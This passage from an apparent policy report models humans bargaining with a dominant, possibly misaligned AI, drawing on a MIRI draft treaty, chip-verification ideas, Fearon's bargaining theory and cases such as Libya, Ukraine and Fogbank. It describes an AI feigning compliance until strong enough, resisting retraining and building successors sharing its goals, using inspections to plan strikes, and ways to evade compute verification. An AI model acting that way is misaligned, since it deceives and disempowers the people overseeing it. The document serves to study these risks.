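For people bargaining with a dominant AI, inspections would therefore lower the AI's suspicion but also help it plan an attack. Suppose the AI expects to lose 20 if people finish a rival, and it thinks there is a 40% chance that they are secretly training one. If it would lose 5 by striking, and the strike would work only half the time, it attacks only when its suspicion is above 50%, so it waits. Now suppose people let it inspect their data centers, and its suspicion falls to 10%. If the inspection also shows it how to make a strike that always works and loses it only 1, it attacks at any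 suspicion above 5%. It would then attack even though it is less suspicious than before.

Humans would have been safe if the inspection had reduced the AI's suspicion to 4%, or had given it less help in planning a strike. The IAEA inspects Iran and is at least separate from the countries that might bomb it. A dominant AI might insist on doing its own inspections, so the same system would look for violations and choose targets. People would want a way to prove, without revealing where the chips were or how to disable them, that no training run had begun.

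### Whether an AI would keep its side for longer

The United States abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal after an election changed its government. It had grown no stronger relative to Iran, and inspectors could point to nothing new that Iran had done. If there is a 10% chance each year that a new government will abandon a deal, the deal has only about a 35% chance of lasting ten years.

A dominant AI would not face elections, and its goals might last much longer than any government's. An AI that found a bargain with humans worthwhile would not drop it merely because a predecessor had signed it. Developers can change a model's goals by retraining it, but a dominant AI would probably resist retraining and build successors that shared its goals, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*.

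But an AI with fixed goals can still change its policy when its circumstances change. In the bargaining model, the AI's goals stay the same, but it concedes less once humans can no longer build a rival. Growing stronger every month gives an AI a reason to leave a deal, and the United States had no such reason when it left the Iran deal in 2018. Stable goals would protect people from the AI suddenly changing its mind, but might also make it more certain to leave eventually.

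Humans would be less reliable than Iran in one respect. Iran had one government that could order every declared plant to obey the limits, while a human promise not to train a rival AI would have to survive elections in several countries and changes of management at several companies. The AI would know this when deciding how much to concede.

A long record of compliance would also be a weaker sign of future compliance from an AI than from a government. When a government honors a deal for years, officials and businesses come to depend on it, and some of them will resist leaving. An AI that planned from the start to break the deal once it was strong enough would have good reason to comply fully until then, so its record would look the same as that of an AI that meant to keep its word.

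## A draft treaty against superintelligence as a model of a promise not to build

Inspectors in Iran could count centrifuges and weigh uranium, but people who promised a dominant AI not to train a rival would have to show that nobody anywhere was training one. No one seems to have written an agreement for making that promise to an AI, though researchers have drafted a treaty in which governments promise each other not to build superintelligence.

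*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's Technical Governance Team, is a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with commentary. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts AI progress until people know how to build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues published a shorter version in 2026 that answers objections to such a prohibition.

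The drafters wanted states to police each other and did not propose the treaty as a promise to an AI, so applying it to a dominant AI is an extrapolation. They do mention that an AI might kill people to stop them from making powerful competitors.

### Limits on training and chips

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a sixth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5. To cover existing open-weight models, it also bans further training of older models above 10²³ FLOP. A new run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who check that it uses only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission.

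Inspectors can't watch every computer, so the draft has them track chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility. Governments have 120 days to register these clusters. A broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction. The drafters calculate that 16 H100s could do 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

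The simplest way to cheat is to leave chips off the register. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centers with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Investigators could look through sales records and interview the technicians who build data centers. New chips are easier to track because few factories make them. The coalition could also cap production to prevent stockpiling.

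People could also spread a large training run over many clusters that are each too small to require registration. In simulations described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent papers, Robi Rahman found that less than $4 billion of hardware arranged this way could exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the draft's limit. At $500,000 per cluster, that is up to 8,000 clusters. Such a project would leave many purchase records and employ many people who might report it.

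The owner of a declared data center could disguise training as something harmless, such as a physics simulation. Inspectors could measure the center's power use, rerun some of its declared work, or fit slow network cables between its chips. Slow cables would hinder training, which needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. MIRI's researchers have built a classifier that detects training from signs such as memory use and power consumption, without reading the data. If inspectors still can't tell what the chips are doing, the draft requires the owner to switch them off.

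The draft gives inspectors access to suspected secret sites within 24 hours, compared with up to 24 days under the 2015 Iran deal. But every member of the coalition's executive council has to approve the inspection. The first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own site. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries keep spying on each other. A dominant AI would have little reason to give such a veto to the people it suspected.

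### Research that needs only a few chips

The draft also bans research into better general-purpose models, more efficient chips and training across scattered sites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help governments check compliance with such a ban. They include rewards for whistleblowers, automated reviews of code, and sting operations in which agents pretend to recruit for a secret project.

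Research into AI methods may leave little physical evidence. Scher cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of that size. Testing whether an idea still works in a large run takes more chips, so inspectors are more likely to notice it.

Researchers are easier to track than small computing clusters, because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the most capable models. Of the possible cheats Scher considers, a competent government with a secret data center is the hardest to catch. Companies mostly obey the law, and rogue academics would probably make slow progress unless they found an entirely new approach.

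AI systems may do most of the research by the time any agreement exists, and Scher points out that they are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers. But a dominant AI would be a far better inspector than any government. If people let it read nearly everything, including their messages and code, it might be able to verify a research ban that states could not.

### How better methods undermine a fixed limit

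Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the compute required for a given capability falls threefold each year. If the required compute falls by a factor of g each year, a result that needs C operations today will fit under a limit of L operations after log(C/L) / log(g) years. The table applies this formula to a result that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today.

| Yearly fall in required compute | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Years until 10²² FLOP is enough |
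|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 16 times | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Only the threefold rate comes from Ho and colleagues. The others are assumptions that show how much depends on the rate, but they may not be extreme, given how little compute Kimi K2.5 needed to match Grok 4. This one comparison is weak evidence of a trend, since Grok 4's developers may have wasted compute. But people secretly building a rival would also be catching up with existing models, so a fast rate may describe their prospects better than the historical average.

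Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. Scher also cites evidence that some of the most important innovations help by different amounts in small and large training runs, so a rate measured at one scale may be wrong at another.

The limit on unregistered chips would also have to shrink. At the threefold rate, it would need to fall from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years to give the same protection. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor people's home computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong and might be impossible.

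A research ban would slow the decline in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Scher guesses, speculatively by his own account, that effort on frontier AI research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level. If 10% of the effort remained and progress slowed in proportion, the fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP would take 42 years instead of 4.2, or 11 years instead of 1.1 if the requirement had been falling sixtyfold a year. Without a research ban, a promise to limit training compute might reassure a dominant AI for only a few years.

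### Enforcement and the end of the agreement

If a party has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, the draft lets it sabotage the project, seize the chips or, as a last resort, bomb the data center. The other parties agree not to retaliate, and the council reviews the attack afterwards. A country can leave with 12 months' notice. It must first give up its large clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable, and it remains subject to attack after it leaves.

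If a promise to a dominant AI used the same terms, it would give the AI advance permission to attack people based on evidence the AI had gathered itself. People might not be able to tell real evidence from an excuse, and no council could punish the AI for a mistake.

The treaty's purpose also limits its use as a model. Most proposals to limit AI development would eventually lift the limits, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), because a lasting ban would forgo the benefits of AI. MIRI's draft has no expiry date, but the last stage of the plan that accompanies it is to build superintelligence safely. For a misaligned dominant AI, an aligned superintelligence might be the most dangerous rival. The misaligned AI would want people to promise never to build one, but nobody alive today can make that promise for people born a century from now.

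The AI might need the promise only until it became more capable than any rival people could build. After that, people could no longer use the promise to bargain.

### What the AI would gain from checking

The measures that would make the promise believable would also make people easier to defeat.

| What the AI wants to rule out | What it would need | What else it could do with that |
|---|---|---|
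| Hidden chips | A register of clusters and access to any building | Destroy or seize the hardware at the start of a war |
| Training on declared chips | Meters and remote off-switches | Stop people from using AI to defend themselves |
| Secret research | Researchers' code, messages and whereabouts | Identify everyone who could lead a rival project |
| A later change of mind | Custody of the chips, or a right to attack | Punish people for whatever it chose to call a violation |

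An AI with all of these powers would have taken most of humanity's bargaining power. People might keep their homes, their work and much of their self-government, which is far better than being killed. But if the AI later wanted those things too, people would have little to bargain with.

The example from the start of the report shows how checking can go too far. With no trust, the AI conceded at most 3.3 out of 100, because it feared a 10% chance of losing everything to a secret rival in peacetime. Suppose moderate inspections cut that risk to 2%, and also cut how much a rival would reduce the AI's value of war from 5 to 4. The AI would then concede up to 10.2. Complete control would eliminate both the risk and the reduction, and the AI would concede at most 8. If that control also made the AI almost certain to win a war with little loss, it would concede close to nothing.

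Two governments can accept intrusive inspections more easily because each also inspects the other. People could ask a dominant AI to reciprocate by limiting its own training and letting them inspect its data centers. If it agreed, it would less easily outgrow people's ability to build a rival, so their promise not to build one would stay valuable. But it would have a strong reason to refuse, and people would struggle to check its compliance. Scher and colleagues expect it to be much harder to verify that an existing AI isn't doing dangerous work than that nobody is creating a new one.

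### Giving up only part of the ability

People could surrender their chips in stages. Scher and colleagues suggest a version of the treaty in which governments first declare data centers with more than 100,000 H100s, then those with more than 10,000, and so on. In a deal with an AI, people could hand over a batch of chips each time the AI delivered something they could keep, such as defenses it couldn't switch off. If the AI could take back everything it had delivered, it would do best to cooperate until it received the last batch and then stop. Libya faced a similar danger when it gave up its weapons programs.

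The order in which people give up computing clusters matters too. They would want to give up small hidden ones first, since these make the AI most suspicious, but the large, visible sites they kept might not survive an attack.

A treaty could also put the chips in someone else's custody. Scher and colleagues mention that the United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, or keep important hardware in other countries that could confiscate it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes proposals in which all signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt development by withholding its key.

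Shared keys would fail when people most needed the chips, because an AI that had just broken the deal would refuse to let them train a rival. People would need a custodian who would release the chips if the AI attacked and keep them locked otherwise. A human custodian might secretly side with other humans, and an AI custodian might help the dominant AI in return for a reward. Either custodian would also need to be protected from the dominant AI.

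Protecting information may be easier than finding such a custodian. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes special-purpose hardware in data centers, together with a jointly verified facility that can run checks without exposing private data. MIRI's researchers propose a device that encrypts a record of everything entering or leaving a data center and gives auditors only digital fingerprints of it. The auditors can then ask the owner to resend some of the data, and can check whether the fingerprints match.

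With tools like these, people could show a dominant AI what their declared chips were doing without revealing their designs. The tools would not hide the building that houses the chips or rule out an undeclared building elsewhere. A dominant AI might also find flaws in the tools that people had missed.

People could also destroy their chips and keep only the ability to make more. Scher and colleagues worry that a country that still had chips might break out of the treaty quickly. They estimate that rebuilding could take a decade or more if countries scrapped both the chips and their supply chain. An AI could believe this promise relatively easily because it would see new factories years before they produced anything.

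For the same reason, the AI could bomb the factories before they were finished. It might not need to, since an AI that doubled its strength every year would be about a thousand times stronger after ten years. Rebuilding would have to take long enough for the AI to notice, but not so long that it could disarm people or outgrow the threat. Storing chips without the cables and power supplies they need might give a delay of weeks or months. But people would need some protection for the stored parts, as North Korea had for its reactor.

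### Which promises of restraint a weak party can make

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a strong party's promise. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that those adversaries would not attack to stop it from getting such AI.

Patell and Guest identify two main obstacles. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that would restrain the United States today might not restrain it once AI had made the country far more powerful. The second, the type shift problem, is that the country's intentions might change, either because new leaders take office or because power changes the current ones.

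A dominant AI promising to treat people well would face the power shift problem in full. People promising not to build a rival would face less of it, because the AI could still punish them until the rival was finished. But their type shift problem would be worse than that of the United States, because their promise would depend on many governments and companies whose leaders keep changing.

| Mechanism | How a strong state could use it | Whether people could use it with a dominant AI |
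|---|---|---|
| Tying hands: make it costly to break the promise later | Public pledges that voters and allies would enforce | Partly, through prison sentences for secret training |
| Sunk or installment costs: pay now or later, whatever happens | Spending money to show good intentions | Hardly, because a cheat would pay too |
| Reducible costs: pay now and recover the cost by complying | Chips held abroad that it forfeits if it attacks | Yes, with an independent custodian |
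| Foreclosure guarantees: make breaking the promise impossible | AI systems that cannot help with an attack | Yes, by destroying chips, but this gives up leverage |
| Active shields: weapons that work only in defense | Systems that fire only after an adversary's aggression | Perhaps, with chips that allow training only after an attack |
| Automatic degradation: lose assets automatically after a breach | Key assets destroyed or locked after a first strike | Perhaps, with chips that disable themselves if someone trains a rival |

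A sacrifice doesn't distinguish honest parties from dishonest ones if it is the same whatever they do later. A state that planned to attack once it was strong enough would gain even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an early war, so it would be at least as willing to make the sacrifice. Likewise, people with a secret training project would gain the most from making the AI less wary.

Reducible costs suit a weak party better. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its chips in another jurisdiction and use them remotely, and would lose them if it broke its promise. They worry that the country might become rich enough not to care about the loss, or strong enough to take the chips back by force. People facing a dominant AI are less likely to become that rich or strong. However, a small group that broke the promise might have no chips in custody, and everyone else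 would lose theirs because of what it did.

Active shields, an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler, are the most useful model for people because they could let people promise not to build a rival AI in peacetime while keeping the threat to build one if attacked. A lock on each chip could block large training runs unless the AI attacked, but the lock would need a way to recognize an attack. The AI might sabotage people too quietly to trigger it, or people might fake an attack to unlock the chips. Scher and colleagues think it would take another two to five years to develop chip controls secure enough to resist competent governments, and their estimate doesn't cover resisting a dominant AI.

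Patell and Guest think restraint is hard to make credible if everyone is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power. They are more hopeful when its adversaries are unsure, because the promise then only has to keep their fear below the level that would make them start a war. A promise to an AI could also work without being perfect. In the example at the start of the report, people benefited from their ability to build a rival once the AI thought they were about 46% likely to keep their word. Inspections of large data centers and a well-enforced research ban might achieve that. But an AI that could strike reliably while losing almost nothing, as in the Osirak example, would have to be at least 95% sure that people were not building a rival. People could probably convince it only by giving it most of the control it would otherwise have to fight for.

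## Libya after it gave up its weapons programs in 2003

People who handed over their chips to reassure a dominant AI would still have to live with that AI afterward, without the chips. Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, took a similar risk when he agreed to give up his nuclear, chemical and long-range missile programs on December 19, 2003. Less than eight years later, rebels with NATO air support overthrew and killed him.

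### What Libya gave up and what it received

Libya had tried for about two decades to get nuclear weapons, mostly by buying parts. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) reports that in 1997 the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan delivered 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more. By October 2000 the Libyans had successfully tested one centrifuge. They started to link the machines into larger groups, but had not completed any by April 2002, when they moved the equipment for security reasons. They also ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a newer type. Large shipments began arriving in December 2002, but without the rotating parts that a centrifuge needs to enrich uranium.

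Libya had a partly assembled uranium conversion plant that had never run, and documents on how to design and make a bomb. The IAEA found no sign that anyone had started work on a weapon, and concluded that Libya could not design or make the components. Gaddafi claimed in 2009 that he had been close to building a bomb, according to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Chronology* (2011), but by then he had a reason to exaggerate what he had given up.

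In return for disarming, Libya would get normal relations with the West. The Congressional Research Service's *Disarming Libya* suggests that Gaddafi wanted foreign investment after 30 years of sanctions had held back the country's oil exports. Some American officials also credited the example of Iraq, which the United States had invaded in March 2003. The United States lifted its sanctions on Libya in stages. In May 2006 it upgraded its Tripoli office to an embassy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Libya* (2010), and it took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

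An American official said in 2005 that Libya had been "amply rewarded". The Arms Control Association's *Details Bedevil Libyan Grand Bargain*, written almost four years after the announcement, describes growing Libyan frustration over "unmet promises". Some of the weapons and materials that Libya had renounced were also still in the country. Even so, Gaddafi got most of what he had bargained for. But other governments could withdraw trade and diplomatic relations, and nobody had promised to keep him in power.

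In February 2011 protests against Gaddafi grew into an armed revolt, and his forces tried to crush it. On March 17 the UN Security Council authorized the use of force to protect civilians, and American, French and British strikes began two days later. NATO soon took command. The rebels captured Tripoli in August and killed Gaddafi in October.

### What North Korea concluded

American and South Korean officials held up Libya as a model for North Korea. 38 North's *Libyan Lessons for North Korea* (2011) cites a 2005 newspaper report that South Korea had sent its foreign minister, Ban Ki-moon, to ask Gaddafi to visit Kim Jong Il and talk him into disarming.

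After the air strikes on Libya began, North Korea's foreign ministry said the United States had used talk of security guarantees and better relations to coax Libya "to disarm itself and then swallowed it up by force" (statement reproduced in Lewis, 2011, *Libya's Lessons for North Korea*). A State Department spokesman replied that Libya's situation had "absolutely no connection" with its decision to disarm (Hwang, 2011, *U.S. dismisses N. Korea's claim Libya's nuke abandonment led to bombings*).

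The spokesman had a good case. A revolt and Gaddafi's response to it led to the intervention, and Libya had been far from building a bomb. After renewing contact with Khan's network, Libya had taken about five years to get a single centrifuge working, so another seven years might not have produced a weapon. Continuing the program would also have kept the sanctions in place and might have provoked an attack like the one on Osirak.

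North Korean officials have pointed out how little nuclear equipment Libya had. In May 2018 Vice President Mike Pence warned that Kim Jong Un might end up like Gaddafi if he didn't make a deal. The Korea Policy Institute's *North Korea Rejects the Libya Model; U.S Cancels the June 12 Summit* (2018) reports that Choe Son Hui, a deputy foreign minister, responded by calling Pence a "political dummy" for comparing North Korea, a nuclear power, to a country that had installed a few pieces of equipment and "fiddled around with them".

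But the State Department's answer covers only what started the intervention, not what might have prevented it. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a New York Times analysis from early March 2011, which found that a Libya without nuclear weapons was much easier to deal with than one that had kept its program. Disarming didn't cause the revolt, but it may have removed one reason for outsiders to stay out of it. Western governments might have hesitated to bomb Gaddafi if they had thought there was even a small chance that he had a nuclear weapon.

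Gaddafi may still have made a good bargain. He gave up a program that was worth little as a deterrent and got seven years of better relations in return. People who can train a serious rival AI would be giving up much more in a similar deal.

### Fearon's model of concessions that shift power

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) studies deals in which the thing one side gives up also makes the other side stronger. In its model, two states divide territory over a series of rounds. In each round, one state demands a share and the other accepts or fights. The chance of winning a fight depends on how much territory each state held in the previous round, so a state that gives up territory will be weaker in the next round, and its opponent can't promise not to ask for more. Powell mentions Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis as an example. It gave up its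 fortified border regions in 1938, and Germany occupied the rest of the Czech lands within six months.

Fearon shows that a state in this position will usually give in to the first demand rather than fight if the territory can be finely divided, neither state likes risk for its own sake, and a small loss of territory causes only a small loss of strength. Under these conditions, the side making demands can always find one that is too small to be worth a war. It takes one slice after another, which Fearon calls "salami tactics".

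In an invented example, a dominant AI and humans each hold 50 out of 100, and the AI makes the demands. Humans would lose 20 by going to war, whether or not they won, and the winner would get all 100 in every round from then on. Both sides value each round half as much as the one before, so that prize is worth 100 + 50 + 25 + … = 200. If humans' chance of winning equals their share, fighting at once is worth 0.5 × 200 − 20 = 80 to them. If they give up 5 instead, they have 45 this round and can still fight in the next, when a war will be worth 0.45 × 200 − 20 = 70. That is worth 35 today, and 45 + 35 = 80, so they have nothing to gain by fighting over the 5. By the same calculation, they give up another 5 in the second round and another 5 in the third.

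The middle column of the table shows this sequence. The other two change how quickly humans' chance of winning falls as they lose resources.

| Humans' share | Chance falls half as fast as the share | Chance falls as fast as the share | Chance falls twice as fast as the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| After round 1 | 43.3 | 45 | 46.7 |
| After round 2 | 38.9 | 40 | 42.2 |
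| After round 3 | 35.9 | 35 | 36.3 |
| In the end | 30 | 0 | 0 |

When humans' strength falls slowly, the demands shrink and humans' share settles at 30%, because they would still win 40% of the time with that share. When their strength falls quickly, humans concede less at first, since each loss does them more harm, but the demands grow until humans have nothing left. Patience slows these losses. If each round counted for 0.9 as much as the one before, humans in the middle column would lose only 0.2 per round.

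### When one concession is too big

In Fearon's model, war becomes likely when a small concession causes a sudden drop in the strength of the state that makes it. He imagines two capitals with a river halfway between them. A state that loses its bank of the river can no longer defend itself, so it may fight to keep the bank even if the land is worth little.

Human chips could be like that river bank. Suppose the AI would win a war 60% of the time while humans have their chips and always once they hand them over, and humans can't concede anything without handing them over. A war would take 10 from the AI's payoff and 20 from humans'. Fighting is worth 0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110 to the AI, more than the 100 it gets from half of everything in every round, so it won't settle for half. Fighting is worth 0.4 × 200 − 20 = 60 to humans. If they hand over the chips, they get at most 50 this round and nothing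 afterwards, so they fight. Both would prefer a permanent split of 58 to 42 over war, since it is worth 116 to the AI and 84 to humans, but nothing would make the AI keep to it once it had the chips.

Fearon finds that wars of this kind happen when power is moderately out of balance. Sides that are nearly equal aren't dissatisfied enough to fight, and a very weak side gives in because it would almost certainly lose. This fits the earlier suggestion that an AI of middling power is the most dangerous.

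### How people could be paid for not building a rival

If people give up the means of enforcing a deal, the AI has to give them what it promised before they do so, or something else has to guarantee that they will get it. In the last example, the AI could prevent the war by giving humans 65 in the same round that they hand over the chips. Humans would prefer this to the 60 they expect from fighting, even if they got nothing later. The AI would have 35 now and everything afterwards, which is worth 135 to it.

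One large transfer is enough only because neither side in the example cares much about the future. If each round counted for 0.9 of the one before, fighting would be worth 0.4 × 1,000 − 20 = 380 to humans, but the AI has only 100 to give in one round. People who care about their grandchildren's future would need a transfer that keeps its value and that the AI can't take back. Medical knowledge might qualify, because people could keep using it without the AI's help. A yearly income from the AI's factories would not, because the AI could stop paying it, just as other governments could stop trading with Gaddafi.

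People would do better to keep their chips in storage, as Iran did with its spare centrifuges. But skills fade when nobody uses them, so keeping a promise not to build a rival AI would still gradually weaken people. The AI could worsen their terms a little each year, and no single year's loss would be worth a war.

Goldstein discusses two other deals that would shift power. The first would give an AI the right to improve itself. The AI would want this right because greater ability helps with almost any goal, and humans would want to refuse it for the same reason. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, since even a small improvement would make the AI more powerful. The second deal would give humans an off-switch. They would be asking the AI to disarm, and it would have to worry that they would use the switch to demand more.

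In Fearon's model, small shifts in power need not cause a war, so a limited right to self-improvement looks more feasible than Goldstein suggests. Humans could let the AI use slightly more training compute each year. But the AI's abilities can also jump suddenly, and Goldstein cites Fearon's paper when he warns that jumps are among the most dangerous kinds of power shift.

An off-switch is harder to introduce gradually. If it covered a tenth of the AI's data centers, the AI could move its important work to the rest and lose little. Most of the loss would come when the switch reached the last few places where the AI could still run. A trade might work better than either concession alone. If the AI accepted a switch while people gave up their chips, the two shifts in power would partly cancel out, though both sides would struggle to judge whether the exchange was even.

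### South Africa and Ukraine

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It had six finished bombs when President F. W. de Klerk's government decided to dismantle them. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and de Klerk revealed in 1993 that the bombs had existed. Nobody attacked South Africa after it disarmed. The government's main fear, of Soviet and Cuban forces in southern Africa, had already faded by then. It also hadn't given up the weapons in exchange for promises, so it didn't depend on anyone else to keep them.

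Ukraine inherited about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. In December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain pledged in Budapest to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine had sent the last warheads to Russia by mid-1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. The Budapest pledges did not commit the United States or Britain to fight for Ukraine.

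Ukraine fits Fearon's model best, because it handed its weapons to the country that later invaded. But Russia had kept control of the launch codes, and experts still disagree about whether Ukraine could have made the warheads usable or afforded to maintain them. If it couldn't, it gave up less power than one would assume from the number of warheads.

Three cases can't establish how dangerous it is to disarm. Even if they were a random sample, two attacks in three cases would be consistent with a true attack rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%. The sample isn't random, because people remember Libya and Ukraine for having been attacked. Russia has not invaded Belarus or Kazakhstan, which also returned Soviet warheads in the 1990s. No one can know for certain whether Libya and Ukraine would have been attacked if they had kept their weapons.

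South Africa, Ukraine and Libya differ most clearly in whether anyone still had a reason to attack them after they disarmed. By 1991 South Africa's foreign enemies had little to gain from a war. Russia still wanted control over Ukraine, and Gaddafi's violence against the revolt gave Western governments a new reason to act against him. A dominant AI that wanted the land, energy and materials people use would be much more like Russia. It would also be growing stronger, and might break its promise sooner than Russia, which took twenty years.

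## Fogbank and the loss of unused skills

If people kept a promise to a dominant AI to stop training large models, they might forget how to train them. This could leave them weaker even if the AI never broke its word. The United States lost a skill in much the same way when it stopped making Fogbank, a classified material used in some of its nuclear warheads.

### What it took to make Fogbank again

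Outside experts think Fogbank is an aerogel (an extremely light solid) that sits between the two stages of a hydrogen bomb. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it in the 1980s, and the government later closed and dismantled the production buildings. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, needed more of it to extend the life of the W76 submarine warhead.

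Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), later investigated what went wrong. Its report *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) found that the NNSA had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left. Only a small pilot plant remained.

The NNSA had foreseen this danger and planned to open a new plant in March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process. In the meantime, some staff would practice in the pilot plant while others looked for a substitute material. But the agency gave up on a substitute almost at once, partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. In 2003 it ran out of money for the pilot plant, and work there did not resume until 2004. The new plant opened about a year late. In March 2007 the NNSA found problems in its final batches and began an emergency effort called "Code Blue", which missed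 its September deadline. The first refurbished warhead was ready in September 2008, a year behind schedule.

GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. Only $22 million of this went to solving the production problems. The NNSA spent $23 million on the substitute after all, and $24 million on keeping the warhead assembly plant on standby, which included keeping its technicians in practice.

Los Alamos National Laboratory published its own account in 2009. According to the summary in TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, engineers reconstructed the process from historical records and produced Fogbank that was purer than the original. But the warhead needed one of the impurities they had removed. The original makers had apparently depended on it without knowing, so they could not have recorded its importance. The engineers had to change the process to put the impurity back.

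In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA says that it never lost the recipe, though retirements "further complicated" the work. The Center argues that bad planning did at least as much harm as the lack of trained staff.

The dates partly support this. The NNSA had allowed two years to relearn the process. The new plant opened in about March 2006, and the agency says it was making good Fogbank by the spring of 2008, so relearning took roughly as long as planned. The year's delay came mostly from the late opening. But the plant was the first new manufacturing facility at Y-12 in 30 years, and GAO thinks that lack of recent experience made trouble more likely. Y-12 may have been out of practice at building plants as well as at making Fogbank.

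Two years would be a long time for people trying to rebuild a threat against a dominant AI. If the AI doubled its strength every year, it would be four times as strong by the time they recovered the lost skill.

### Knowledge that is hard to write down

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that weapons design depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which exists in people rather than in words, equations or diagrams. They define its opposite, explicit knowledge, as knowledge that people can write down and transfer "by impersonal means" (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). People usually learn tacit knowledge by working with someone who has it. MacKenzie and Spinardi think that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been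 "uninvented", and making them again would partly mean reinventing them.

In an article for The Independent, they give an example from the first atomic bomb. The physicists expected the hard part to be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand people, many of them for engineering work the physicists had underestimated.

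However, people with good records and a strong motive can often recover a technology quickly. In an experiment in the 1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design in about three years. They did not have to build the bomb, though, and much of the tacit knowledge would matter at that stage. Motivation also sped up the recovery of Fogbank. Work at the pilot plant stopped in 2003 because the NNSA had other priorities, but once the failed batches became an emergency, engineers solved the problem in about a year. People whom a dominant AI had just betrayed would also be strongly motivated.

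They would probably have better records too. The code, data and logs of a training run are already on computers, and an engineer can run old code again to see what it does. A chemical recipe is harder to check. But a training run could have its own version of the Fogbank impurity, such as a programming error or an odd set of documents that happens to improve the model. Someone working from a tidied-up description would leave it out. It is also hard to write down how an experienced engineer decides that a run is failing and should stop.

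### What happens to skills when AI does the work

A promise not to train a rival wouldn't by itself stop people from programming or doing science. They could lose those skills anyway if AI did the work for them.

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills this way comes from medicine. In *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without the tool in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

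The true fall could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study didn't randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, so the doctors' workload or the mix of patients may explain part of the difference. The results also can't show whether the doctors had lost some ability or were just paying less attention on days without the tool. If they were just less attentive, they might recover within days of permanently losing the tool.

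In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), an experiment published by Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers, most of them junior, learn an unfamiliar Python library by completing short tasks with it. A randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant for help. On a quiz straight afterwards, that half averaged 50% and the others averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Those with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be chance.

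How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who asked it to explain things did much better on the quiz than those who had it write the code. But the participants chose how to use it, so the more curious ones may simply have learned more. The experiment also covered only one short session, so it didn't measure effects over a career.

Neither study tested what happens to a skill that people don't use at all for ten years. The Anthropic result is probably more relevant to a long promise, because the people who know how to train a large model today will eventually retire. If a tenth of them left each year and nobody replaced them, fewer than half would remain after seven years and about an eighth after twenty. Any replacements would have to learn from AI systems that do most of the work, and perhaps from a dominant AI that would prefer them not to learn.

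### A threat that stays the same size while the AI grows

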